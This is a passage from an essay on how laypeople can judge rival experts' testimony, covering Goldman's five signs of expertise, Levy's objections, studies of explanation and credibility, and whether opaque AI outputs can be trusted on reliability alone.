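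Experiments 4 and 5 are better evidence that reliability affects confidence, because Tešić and Hahn assigned it at random. Dave was either a high school student with a project on the Black Death or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. In Experiment 5, an explanation raised confidence by about 11 points for non-experts and 5 for experts, making a non-expert with an explanation almost as persuasive as an expert without one. The experts had less room to rise, but that is not the only reason for the difference. If we convert the average confidences to odds, an explanation still had a larger effect for non-experts, multiplying the odds by about 1.6, compared with 1.3 for experts. Experiment 4 found a difference in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

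Tešić and Hahn conjecture that hearers treat an explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. If they do, we would expect this pattern. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a hearer starts at 50% confidence in a claim. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the speaker knows the answer, and that otherwise she is as likely to be wrong as right. When she asserts the claim without explaining it, his confidence rises to 60%. Then she explains, and he thinks that people who know the answer are three times as likely to give an explanation like hers as people who don't. His estimate of the chance that she knows rises to 43%, and his confidence in the claim rises to 71%. If he had started with an 80% chance that she knows, the same explanation would have raised his confidence only from 90% to 96%.

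This hearer's justification is external, because he used the explanation as evidence about the speaker without assessing whether it was correct. That can be reasonable if people who don't know the answer find such explanations harder to produce, but in the case of the quarantines they probably wouldn't.

He may not notice that he has done this. He knows only that he heard about people avoiding rats and fleas and now finds the claim more likely, which may feel much the same as having checked the argument. If he thinks he *has* checked it, he may count the explanation twice, once because it made the speaker seem competent and again because it seemed sound. Suppose the explanation deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Starting from 50%, he should end up at 60%, but if he multiplies his odds by 1.5 twice, he will end up at 69%.

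Tešić and Hahn think the same inference could explain the neuroscience results, since a mention of brain scans may suggest that the explanation comes from an expert. They also cite a study by Eriksson, in which non-experts thought more highly of research when its abstract included equations that made no sense in context. If they are right, laypeople in these experiments were partly judging the author they imagined. Technical terms did no better than plain references to the brain, which is weak evidence against this view because jargon would presumably be a stronger sign of expertise. But any mention of the brain might be enough to suggest an expert author.

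### When laypeople tell good explanations from bad

Tešić and Hahn tested only good explanations, so their results cannot show whether a poor one would have made people trust Dave less. The neuroscience experiments did include poor explanations, and laypeople on average rated the good ones higher. In the 2015 experiment with matched lengths, good explanations averaged 0.58 (SD 1.68) and bad ones −0.13 (SD 1.80). If we treat the ratings as bell-shaped, about 64% of good explanations' ratings and 47% of bad ones' were above zero. Being satisfied, meaning giving a rating above zero, therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.35, which should raise someone's probability that an explanation is good from 50% to about 57%. The invented novice's ratio was 1.125, so real laypeople did somewhat better here.

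However, the bad explanations were circular. A layperson who knows no psychology can still notice that an explanation merely repeats the finding, just as the patient can notice that his physician has used someone else's weight. People would probably do worse if the fault lay in an esoteric premise. The experiments also tested whether people could recognise a genuine explanation of a real finding, which is easier than telling whether a claim is true.

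Väth and colleagues found a similarly modest ability in an online study with 430 people and the original 18 findings. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the scale from −3 to +3. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. More expert participants were not detectably better at separating good explanations from bad, but only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could easily have missed a difference. In an earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a gap about three times as wide.

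They also report on 887 biology and biochemistry students who rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in a lecture course between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to +2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while both bad versions stayed near zero. Adding neuroscience did not make the explanations more appealing to these students. Their scientific training may explain this, but so may the choice of finding, since people with comparable education in the online study showed a similar pattern for the curse of knowledge. Ratings in that study varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

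Seeing two explanations together seems to help people judge them. When Weisberg and colleagues had 255 people compare a good explanation with a bad one, they generally chose the good one, perhaps because a restatement looks emptier next to a real reason. They failed to do so when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin found that neuroscience had a *stronger* effect when the same people saw explanations with and without it. Comparison may make differences easier to notice, including irrelevant ones. A patient comparing two oncologists' explanations is more likely to notice that one is circular, but also that one mentions a brain scan.

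Training in scientific method may help more, even when it comes from outside the field. Jones describes a study in which Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would admit scientific testimony in court. Judges with formal scientific training, even if it was only a continuing-education course on methods, were more willing to admit the valid testimony, while those without it were more willing to admit the flawed testimony. Hardwig said he lacked this kind of knowledge when he read about mass media and voters, and it takes far less time to acquire than a doctorate in political science.

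## Judging the expert instead of the argument

When two oncologists recommend different treatments, a patient who cannot tell which explanation is right can still try to judge which oncologist is more likely to be right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the patient could use: how the two perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and other experts' ratings of them, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. All five give external justification. Goldman does not claim that the list is complete or say how to combine the different kinds of evidence.

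Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these signs and that they are appropriate for telling reliable experts from unreliable ones. But he thinks a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust can't apply them well enough to find out, because applying them well takes expertise.

### Performance in argument

Suppose the patient watches the oncologists, Adams and Baker, argue. Whenever Baker gives evidence for her treatment, Adams offers a rebuttal, but Baker never has an answer to his evidence. The patient can't tell whether the rebuttals are true, but he may still think that Adams knows more, because that best explains the pattern, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this "indirect argumentative justification". He treats it as an inconclusive sign, and gives even less weight to quick, smooth answers, which coaching can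 produce. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner, as in adversarial courts.

Levy thinks coaching can supply the rebuttals too. A lobbyist who has prepared for a climate debate will have an answer to every point, and a layperson can't tell a convincing answer from a correct one. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. If he is even roughly right, trusting whoever seems to win can be worse than choosing at random. For example, if a hired advocate seems to beat a real expert in six debates out of ten, an audience that always trusts the winner will be right only four times in ten.

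The best way for a layperson to judge a dispute is probably to look for a failure to answer an objection, instead of asking who won. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) gives the example of an evolution denier who says that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged ungulate to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that repeating the claim doesn't answer the paleontologist. Anderson calls this kind of failure "dialogic irrationality".

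She finds the same pattern in a dispute about a 1998 reconstruction of past temperatures. Critics attacked it in 2003. The National Academy of Sciences found errors but confirmed the substance of the reconstruction, and one of its authors corrected the errors and published new work with better data. Critics still alleged fraud in the 1998 paper as though none of this had happened. Fluency helps less in a written dispute that lasts years than on a stage.

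But this test is easy to pass. If the denier had said that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but his reply would have looked like an answer. Anderson accepts that a layperson could not then fault him for dialogic irrationality. The test therefore rules out people who don't respond, but not Levy's trained debaters. Like spotting a contradiction in an explanation, it gives the patient a reason to reject an expert more often than a reason to trust one.

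### Agreement among experts

Patients often seek a second opinion, and Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show what one is worth. Let $X(H)$ mean that expert X believes the claim H. If a novice learns that both X and Y believe it, the likelihood ratio of the two opinions together is

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the ratio for X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Such a follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the right-hand fraction is 1. The follower's agreement therefore adds nothing, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

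Suppose the patient thinks a treatment is as likely to be right for him as wrong. Adams recommends such treatments 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, so his recommendation has a ratio of 4 and raises the patient's confidence from 0.5 to 0.8. Then a colleague agrees with Adams. The table uses invented numbers to show how this should affect the patient's confidence for four kinds of colleague.

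| Colleague | Agrees if Adams is right | Agrees if Adams is wrong | Factor added | Patient's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows Adams | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Follows Adams 40% of the time, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Trained with Adams but partly thinks for herself | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Independent and as good as Adams | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.94 |

"Independent" here means conditionally independent: once we know whether the treatment is right, knowing Adams's opinion doesn't help us predict his colleague's. They will still agree quite often, because both are often right. The patient needs a colleague who agrees with Adams more often when he is right than when he is wrong. A colleague who disagrees with Adams most of the time may look independent, but if she is just as likely to agree with him when he is wrong, her agreement is no better evidence than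 a blind follower's.

Goldman describes two ways the colleague's opinion could be at least partly independent of Adams's. She could reach it separately, for example by examining the patient herself. Or she could listen to his reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and conclude that those objections fail. So her opinion can still add some evidence even if she has read his notes.

Counting the experts on each side can therefore mislead. Suppose ten oncologists, including Adams, recommend Adams's treatment, but the other nine are only repeating what he says, while two who worked separately recommend Baker's. If one of the treatments is right, and each of the three independent opinions has a ratio of 4, the odds for Adams's treatment are 4 to 16. The patient should give it a 20% chance of being right, despite the ten votes to two. For similar reasons, Goldman says he would not want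 novices to believe creationists merely because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

To use any of this, the patient has to know how dependent the experts are on each other, and Levy argues that he can't. Scientists constantly rely on work they haven't checked. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because others in her field have abandoned them. The appropriate amount of deference differs between fields and even between subfields, so only someone who knows the field can tell whether its members defer too much. People who dissent from a consensus know that it looks impressive, and often accuse its members of groupthink or of keeping dissenters out of the journals, but a novice can't judge whether the accusation is true.

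Goldman rejects John Pollock's suggestion that we may treat experts' opinions as independent unless we have evidence that they aren't. He points out that people who work in the same field often share teachers and other influences.

A better reply is that the patient can learn from a second opinion without knowing whether the colleague is independent, because he can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she follows Adams blindly and that she is independent and as good as Adams. For him, the probability that she agrees is then 90% if Adams is right (halfway between 100% and 80%) and 60% if Adams is wrong (halfway between 100% and 20%). These are the figures in the third row of the table, so her agreement should raise his confidence to 86%.

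This works less well for a large consensus. Suppose nine colleagues all agree with Adams, and the patient thinks it equally likely that all nine are blind followers and that all nine are independent. Nine independent oncologists this reliable would all endorse a right treatment only 13% of the time, so their unanimity is evidence that they are following. The patient's confidence should rise only to 0.82, which is lower than if he had heard from just one colleague. But if eight agree and one dissents, he can rule out that all nine are blind followers, so he should be nearly certain that Adams is right.

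Real colleagues rarely think identically or entirely independently, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally. They do suggest that Levy is right to worry about groupthink, since a moderate suspicion of it can remove most of the value of a unanimous consensus. They also suggest that a novice who doesn't know the field can check whether members of the group ever disagree with each other and keep their jobs. A dissenter from outside the group doesn't show that members can do this. The same formula applies when several AI models give the same answer, which a later section discusses.

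### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A medical school gives a student a degree when its examiners are satisfied that she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they regard as the basic facts. This is useful to patients if the examiners are good, but if the whole field is mistaken, the degree shows that she has learned its mistakes. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials are common but, according to Dawes, actual expertise is very much in doubt.

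Anderson gives laypeople a more detailed guide, which ranks people's expertise on a scientific question in eight levels. The lower levels include, in rising order, laypeople, people with a first degree in science, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and those with doctorates in the field itself. The top three are researchers who regularly publish in the field, researchers whose work other experts build on, and the field's leaders. The weight of a person's testimony should rise with their level, most steeply over the top three. Anyone with a web browser can usually find out someone's level.

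Levy replies that long-running disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides. He names Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, as an ally of the people who spread doubt about climate science. Opponents of Covid vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. The novice can't easily get around this by asking other experts to rate the rivals, because he would then have to decide which raters to trust.

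The obvious answer is to count the people with good credentials instead of looking for one. Anderson describes the Oregon Petition against the theory of global warming, which claimed 31,072 signers by 2008. Only about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of these and found one active climate researcher. A 2010 study of researchers with at least 20 publications in climate science found that 97–98% supported the theory. A layperson who looked only at Seitz would have missed how widely climate researchers supported it.

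However, counting experts is a way of measuring agreement, so the novice still has to ask whether the experts are independent. Levy expects dissenters to say that the journals shut them out. If they are right, a count of people who publish is biased against them. Credentials are probably most useful for deciding whose agreement to count.

People with credentials in a field may not know much more than anyone else. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that an expert's opinion is weak evidence, because many experiments have found experts no better than novices (or even chance) at forecasting, diagnosis and other judgments under uncertainty. He adds that experts share most of novices' biases. For example, both physicians and patients make different decisions about a treatment depending on whether it is described as a potential gain or a potential loss.

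The evidence about bias doesn't show much by itself, since a physician could be as easily swayed by wording as her patient and still be right far more often. The evidence about accuracy is more worrying, but it need not apply equally to every field. According to *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, which draws on cognitive psychology, true expertise can develop only where cues are reliably related to outcomes and people have the opportunity to learn those relationships. A novice can make some use of this by asking whether an oncologist usually finds out how her patients did, and how soon. If she doesn't, she has had little chance to learn from her mistakes, even if she is highly qualified.

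### Interests and biases

Goldman's claim about interests is only that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about her rival, and no other grounds for choosing between them, he should trust the rival more. The bias need not involve lying, because people with a stake in the answer can be sincerely wrong.

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and others compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs by sponsor. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

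To estimate how much this might matter to a reader, suppose that both groups of studies covered equally good drugs, that the nonprofit studies were always right, and that the company-sponsored studies never gave a good drug an unfavourable verdict. Out of 100 drugs, 62 are then good enough to avoid an unfavourable verdict, but 95 avoid one in the company-sponsored studies. Only 62 of those 95, or 65%, are good, so a reader who learns that a company-sponsored study did not find against a drug should raise his confidence in it only from 62% to 65%. An unfavourable verdict from a company-sponsored study would be conclusive, because on these assumptions a good drug never receives one.

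The assumptions could be wrong. Companies may have mostly sponsored studies of drugs they already expected to do well, which would produce a gap without any bias in the analysis. A patient reading one report can't tell whether its analysis is biased, and would be sensible to look for a report from a different sponsor.

Levy points out that in a long dispute each side accuses the other of bias, and that neither accusation is absurd. Many scientists depend on grants for part of their salaries, and they also want prestige. He thinks these motives must be part of any explanation of science's recent trouble replicating published results. Defenders of a consensus often answer that a scientist who overturned it would become famous. Levy replies that she would need years of funding and the help of many colleagues to get the evidence, and that the same pressures might keep her from getting either.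 He doesn't believe climate scientists are as compromised as industry lobbyists, but he argues that a novice who seriously wonders whether they are can't find out by comparing incentives.

Incentives can be hard to recognise too. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see how that money corrupted the debate while government research funding did not.

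In ordinary cases, though, the comparison can be easy. The patient doesn't need to understand oncology to learn that Baker receives a fee whenever she prescribes a certain drug and that Adams earns the same salary whatever he prescribes. How each of them earns money is an exoteric question. Levy's objection is much stronger for grants, where a researcher's income depends on her conclusions only indirectly, if at all. It is strongest for a bias shared by a whole field, and Goldman himself says that novices will have difficulty detecting one.

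### Track records

Goldman thinks that a record of past success may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes tell which of an expert's past answers were right without being experts themselves, because an esoteric statement can later become exoteric. For example, a novice can't work out in advance whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, but can see it if it happens. If astronomers' predictions of eclipses keep coming true, people can infer that astronomers have some special way of knowing about them, without learning what it is. Similarly, a driver who couldn't have said what was wrong with her car can tell that it starts after the mechanic's repair.

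A verified expert can also vouch for others. If some astronomers have proved themselves and then train students, their students are plausibly good too. Goldman therefore thinks that novices who can check a few experts' records may be justified in trusting many others whose records they can't check.

One problem is that a good track record can be the result of luck. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one of them will. How much a perfect score should impress a reader who sees nothing else depends on how many of the 1,000 are experts. If 10 of them are experts instead of guessers, each with a 90% chance of getting any one question right, we would expect perfect scores from about 3.5 experts and one guesser, so someone with a perfect score has a 78% chance of being an expert. With only one such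 expert, that chance falls to 26%.

Goldman notes that many questions are hard to answer correctly by luck. A physician who picks a drug that works has chosen from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon could have gone wrong in indefinitely many ways. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, but we can test for luck by choosing a forecaster first and then asking them ten more questions. Someone who is only guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

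Another difficulty, Levy argues, is that an observable result may not answer the question that matters. If a driver's new brake pads work well, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the car may not have needed them. To find out whether the mechanic replaces pads too often, Levy says, one would have to compare many drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Patients have the same problem, because many would have recovered without treatment. Goldman's own example requires that the treated system recover faster than untreated ones, which one patient can't observe.

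In public disputes, even experts may disagree about an expert's track record. Levy's example is whether lockdowns during the Covid pandemic did more good than harm. The answer depends partly on how recessions affect health, and the evidence conflicts. One study attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to the 2008 recession, and another links it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If researchers can't agree on whether past advice was right, a novice has little hope of judging it. He would also have to decide whether an epidemiologist's or an economist's track record was relevant.

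Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know the track records of rival experts, and that a juror, for instance, has no chance to look them up. The remaining disagreement is about how much these occasional cases matter. Levy says that when a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. This seems right, but it also means that ongoing disputes are a poor sample for judging how useful records are. Hardly anyone now argues about whether astronomers can predict eclipses, presumably because their record settled the matter.

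### Extending trust and founding it

Levy's general argument starts from "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. For example, a virologist might decide for himself that the harms of a lockdown outweigh its benefits. Such judgments are usually less reliable than those of people in the field, so learning that a belief came from one is a defeater for it. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between rival experts is doing much the same thing with even less skill.

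Levy thinks the signs still let people *extend* trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a person with a degree from one of them, and therefore that person's claims. But a climate sceptic who trusts other institutions can follow the same procedure, check his experts' credentials just as carefully, and end up believing the opposite. So the signs can't show that one of these people trusts well and the other badly, though Levy thinks Goldman wanted them to do this.

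Evidence about what people do gives Levy some support. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) compare Goldman's list with the ways of assessing messages that Hugo Mercier found in a large review of the psychological evidence. People consider whether a source has been right before, what the majority thinks, and whether the source has a reason to be careful. The two lists overlap a great deal, so most people probably don't need to be told to use the checks on Goldman's list. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also observe that Goldman assumes that novices are competent and unbiased.

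Anderson reports how far real people can be from this. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science, and asked whether each was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert. When an author said that global warming posed a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was an expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors said that the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. A person who already has good reason to believe that the risk is high may reasonably think less of someone who denies it. But then the credentials do very little to change anyone's mind.

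Unlike Levy, Anderson concludes that laypeople have the capacity to judge experts but often lack the disposition to use it, because of misleading news reports, segregation by political opinion, and the influence of their values. To demonstrate the capacity, she supposes a layperson with a high-school education who types "global warming" into Google. The first lasting result was the Wikipedia article, which led through links to surveys of climate scientists, reports by national academies, and the facts about the Oregon Petition.

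This shows that the information was easy to find, but it may not answer Levy, because the layperson has to trust Wikipedia and the national academies, and a sceptic might trust neither. But some of the checks involve no climate science, so it is hard to see them as trespassing on climatology. For example, Anderson's reader could have reached a page documenting that many people on a US Senate list of more than 700 dissenting scientists were not scientists, and that others accepted the theory and had objected to being listed. A suspicious reader could look some of them up.

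Johnny Brennan, whose 2020 paper Levy discusses, takes a position between these two. He argues that Anderson's criteria are harder to use than she thinks, and that the novices who most need them, those who already hold the wrong opinion, will probably be the worst at using them. He suggests that novices should examine themselves as well as the experts. For example, people who dismiss an author could ask whether they would have accepted the same credentials from someone who agreed with them. The people in Kahan's experiment could have asked themselves this without knowing anything about the climate. Doing so might have made them more consistent, though it would not have shown them which universities to trust.

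Levy's claim that each of the five signs requires deep knowledge of a science and its structure therefore seems too strong. It fits the disputes he mostly discusses, in which one side has money and a motive to imitate expertise, but not the case of a patient who finds out who pays Baker or a driver whose car starts. The comparison with trespassing also makes reliability sound all-or-nothing. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is far from reliable, but it still raises a patient's confidence from 50% to 60%, which is useful when he has to choose some treatment. However, an imitator can push the ratio below 1, as in the debate that the hired advocate usually wins. Some signs are much easier to imitate than others. Fluent rebuttals are easy to produce, and an imitator can set up an institute to award prizes, but a record of correct eclipse predictions is difficult to fake.

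### Where trust could start

If people only ever extend trust they already have, we still need to explain how they first came to trust anyone. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows how trust could arise among people who begin with no idea whom to trust. The study used the probabilities that 376 real people had given to 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half of the claims were true. Each person was represented in a simulation by an agent with an urn, which held one ticket for every agent, including itself.

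In each round, every agent picks a claim at random and draws a ticket from its urn to decide whom to consult. The program then reveals whether the claim is true and compares the two agents' answers by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability an agent gave and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If the consulted agent did better, the asker adds a ticket with that agent's name to its urn. Otherwise it adds one with its own name. Over many rounds, agents came to consult the more accurate ones more often, although they never kept track records or reasoned about who was reliable. They learned faster when they pooled their tickets, which works like a shared reputation.

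These agents needed no expertise to ground their trust, but they learned the truth after every consultation. People usually find out whether a mechanic was right, but seldom whether an expert was right about lockdowns. Douven and Kriegeskorte also say that their aim is purely descriptive and that whether such trust is justified needs further argument. Still, their simulation makes it plausible that trust can start in fields where people learn the right answers and then spread as Goldman describes, from proven experts to the people they train. Levy could reply that someone still has to judge whether success in one field carries over to another, and novices are probably worst at that judgment.

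Another starting point is Burge and Foley's view that a speaker's bare assertion gives the hearer a default entitlement to believe it. Goldman reports that Burge regards this as an a priori principle, one that does not rest on experience of how often people tell the truth. Both views are partly a response to the worry that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to infer that it is usually true.

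Goldman is not convinced that we need such a principle. When people talk about a cat in front of a small child, she can see the cat and see that the speaker is looking at it. She could therefore get good evidence quite early that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't pursue the point, and the evidence wouldn't extend very far, since an oncologist talks about things that neither she nor the patient can see in this way.

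If hearers have a default entitlement to believe what they are told, trust can be justified without prior reasons. But this entitlement supports trusting rival oncologists equally, and it applies to every hearer. The climate sceptic was as entitled as anyone else to believe the first people who talked to him about the climate, so default entitlement can't distinguish good trust from bad, which is the contrast Levy finds missing.

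Externalists such as Kappel hold that reliable trust can give knowledge without accessible reasons. If so, a person who grew up trusting good sources and extends that trust to new ones may know that the climate is warming. Her neighbour, who started with bad sources and extended his trust in the same way, does not know what he thinks he knows, even if neither of them can detect the difference. Levy accepts that people can gain knowledge from experts in this way, and he advises them to "trust well". He admits that this advice may not be very useful, and it certainly doesn't help someone who is unsure whether his own sources are good.

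Levy also describes Goldman as an externalist. Goldman has defended reliabilism in other work, but in this paper he says he is trying to stay neutral between internalist and externalist accounts of justification. This limits Levy's criticism. Levy would be right that the five signs fail if they had to prove from nothing that a novice trusts the right people, but Goldman asked what evidence a novice could have for believing one expert more than another. He concluded that such evidence sometimes exists, and called the result "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

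Levy would rather make the signs of expertise more reliable than train novices to read them better. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants similar institutions and rules for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to notice than charlatans. If only people who have passed a demanding examination may call themselves oncologists, the title has a higher likelihood ratio as evidence of expertise, which helps even a patient who has never thought about how to judge experts. Levy acknowledges that whoever decides which experts to make prominent will have a great deal of power and will be tempted to abuse it.

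## Whether an AI output can be trusted without an explanation

Suppose the patient's hospital runs his scan through an AI system, which outputs the word "malignant" and a probability. He has no explanation to assess, so any justification he has for believing the output must be external. He may not lose much by this, since he could get little from his physician's explanation. But the physician's colleagues could have checked her reasoning, and possibly nobody can check the system's. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters if the system is usually right.

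### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust in an AI system "intrinsic" if it comes from the system's reasoning process and "extrinsic" if it comes from the system's behaviour. For intrinsic trust, users have to understand how the system really reaches its decisions, and the process has to match what they already expect of good reasoning. For extrinsic trust, users rely on an evaluation, such as results on test cases, results in actual use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. Jacovi and colleagues compare extrinsic trust to trusting a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

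In their account, people trust a system to do something in particular, such as classify scans correctly or treat patients of different races equally. The trust is *warranted* if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a system because of its attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate systems, so the interface is weak evidence of accuracy, and by the likelihood ratio it gives the user a little external justification. But he would trust the system just as much if someone made its predictions worse, so his trust is unwarranted even if the system always does what he trusts it to do.

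This suggests an experiment outlined by Jacovi and colleagues, in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. If doctors accept 80% of the outputs of a working system and 78% of the outputs of a damaged one, hardly any of their trust is warranted. But the doctors would need a chance to find out about the damage. Someone who trusts a system because of a published test will go on trusting it until there is a new test, and that seems reasonable.

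Jacovi and colleagues also claim that a layperson can't gain intrinsic trust in a system that does a complex expert task, however simple the system is. A decision tree, for example, reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. A patient could follow a small one from "Is kidney function below 60?" to "Give half the dose" without knowing whether 60 is the right cut-off. The physician's standard dose of 2 mg per kg poses the same problem.

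The claim seems slightly too strong, because laypeople have some relevant expectations. One of the paper's own examples is that a system should not base a decision on the number of commas in a text. A patient who saw that his dose depended on the commas in his referral letter would know something was wrong. As with human explanations, he can find a reason for distrust more easily than one for trust.

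Their distinction doesn't quite match the one between internal and external justification. They count trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies as intrinsic, and say that the user need not understand the studies, only see that they are respectable and that their claims match the doctor's. A patient who compares the claims checks a little of the content, but the respectability of a study is a fact about a source, so most of his justification is external. Conversely, if an AI system prints a valid proof that has nothing to do with how it found the theorem, a mathematician who checks the proof has complete internal justification without any intrinsic trust.

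Knowing how a system works can help a user even when its accuracy stays the same. Jacovi and colleagues compare two systems that each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One guesses at random, while the other is right more often about some kinds of people than others. Suppose the second gives the right answer for 90% of patients under 50 and 10% of older patients, with equal numbers in each group. A doctor who knows this can accept its answers for the younger patients, reverse them for the older ones, and be right 90% of the time. However, the hospital could also find this pattern without an explanation, by testing the system on each age group separately.

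### Opaque processes and reliable results

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given their nature, they could never know all of those elements. A physician's reasoning is opaque to a patient, but not essentially, because the patient could have gone to medical school. A large neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values set in training, is probably essentially opaque to everyone, including its developers.

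Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps of a computation. The steps may go by too fast to see, or the person may have them all but be unable to check them in a reasonable time. Even ordinary software can have too many possible paths to check. A program with 80 independent yes-or-no branches has about $10^{24}$ paths, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need about 38 million years to test them all.

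A sceptic can therefore argue that nobody has justification for believing the results of most computer simulations in science, because justification requires that someone be able to go through the steps of the computation, and no human can. Durán and Formanek accept that the simulations are opaque but reject this requirement. They point out that mathematicians use methods such as induction to know facts about all the natural numbers without examining each one. The comparison gives weaker support than it might, because a mathematician can check every step of a proof by induction, which then covers every number, while tests of a simulation don't establish whether its results are correct in untested cases.

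Their positive view, "computational reliabilism", adapts process reliabilism to computer simulations. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does its mathematics correctly and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
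- the knowledge of the experts who build and use it.

These sources must themselves be reliable, but they don't require anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Formanek think much of their account extends to other uses of computers. The sources might also help the patient decide whether to believe an output, because he could use test results but not reliability that nobody has tested.

Medicine supplies another argument for putting reliability first. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some well-explained treatments, however, turned out badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. If medical theories are this unreliable,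 a good test may be worth more than a good explanation, and insisting on explanations can do harm. If an opaque system detects 95% of cancers and an explainable one detects 90%, a hospital that insists on the explainable system will miss five more cancers in every hundred.

But good test results can conceal a serious fault. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. The network's predictions matched the records, but a hospital that used them to decide who could go home might have killed people. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records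 contained the same pattern.

Caruana and his colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. A defender of reliability can say that the network was only known to be reliable at predicting deaths under existing care, and that the hospital should have tested the decisions it meant to base on those predictions. That is true, but patients could have died in such a test. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could spot the problem by looking at the model, though a patient would probably have missed it. So even if reliability is what matters in the end, inspection is sometimes the safest way to find out that a test has measured the wrong thing.

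### Opaque systems and opaque experts

Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that people already depend on reasoning they can't follow. Someone who evacuates their home because of a hurricane forecast is acting responsibly, even though the meteorologist's reasoning is opaque to them. Ross thinks people want transparency in AI mainly as a stand-in for trustworthiness. If institutions could establish trustworthiness another way, as medical boards do for doctors, we could sometimes do without transparency.

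Ross would still limit the use of opaque systems. Adapting Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts, she would allow one for an important task only if neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, no transparent system could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harms of failure and of leaving the task undone. She notes that many existing uses may fail these conditions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Ross quotes, wrote in 2019 that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box.

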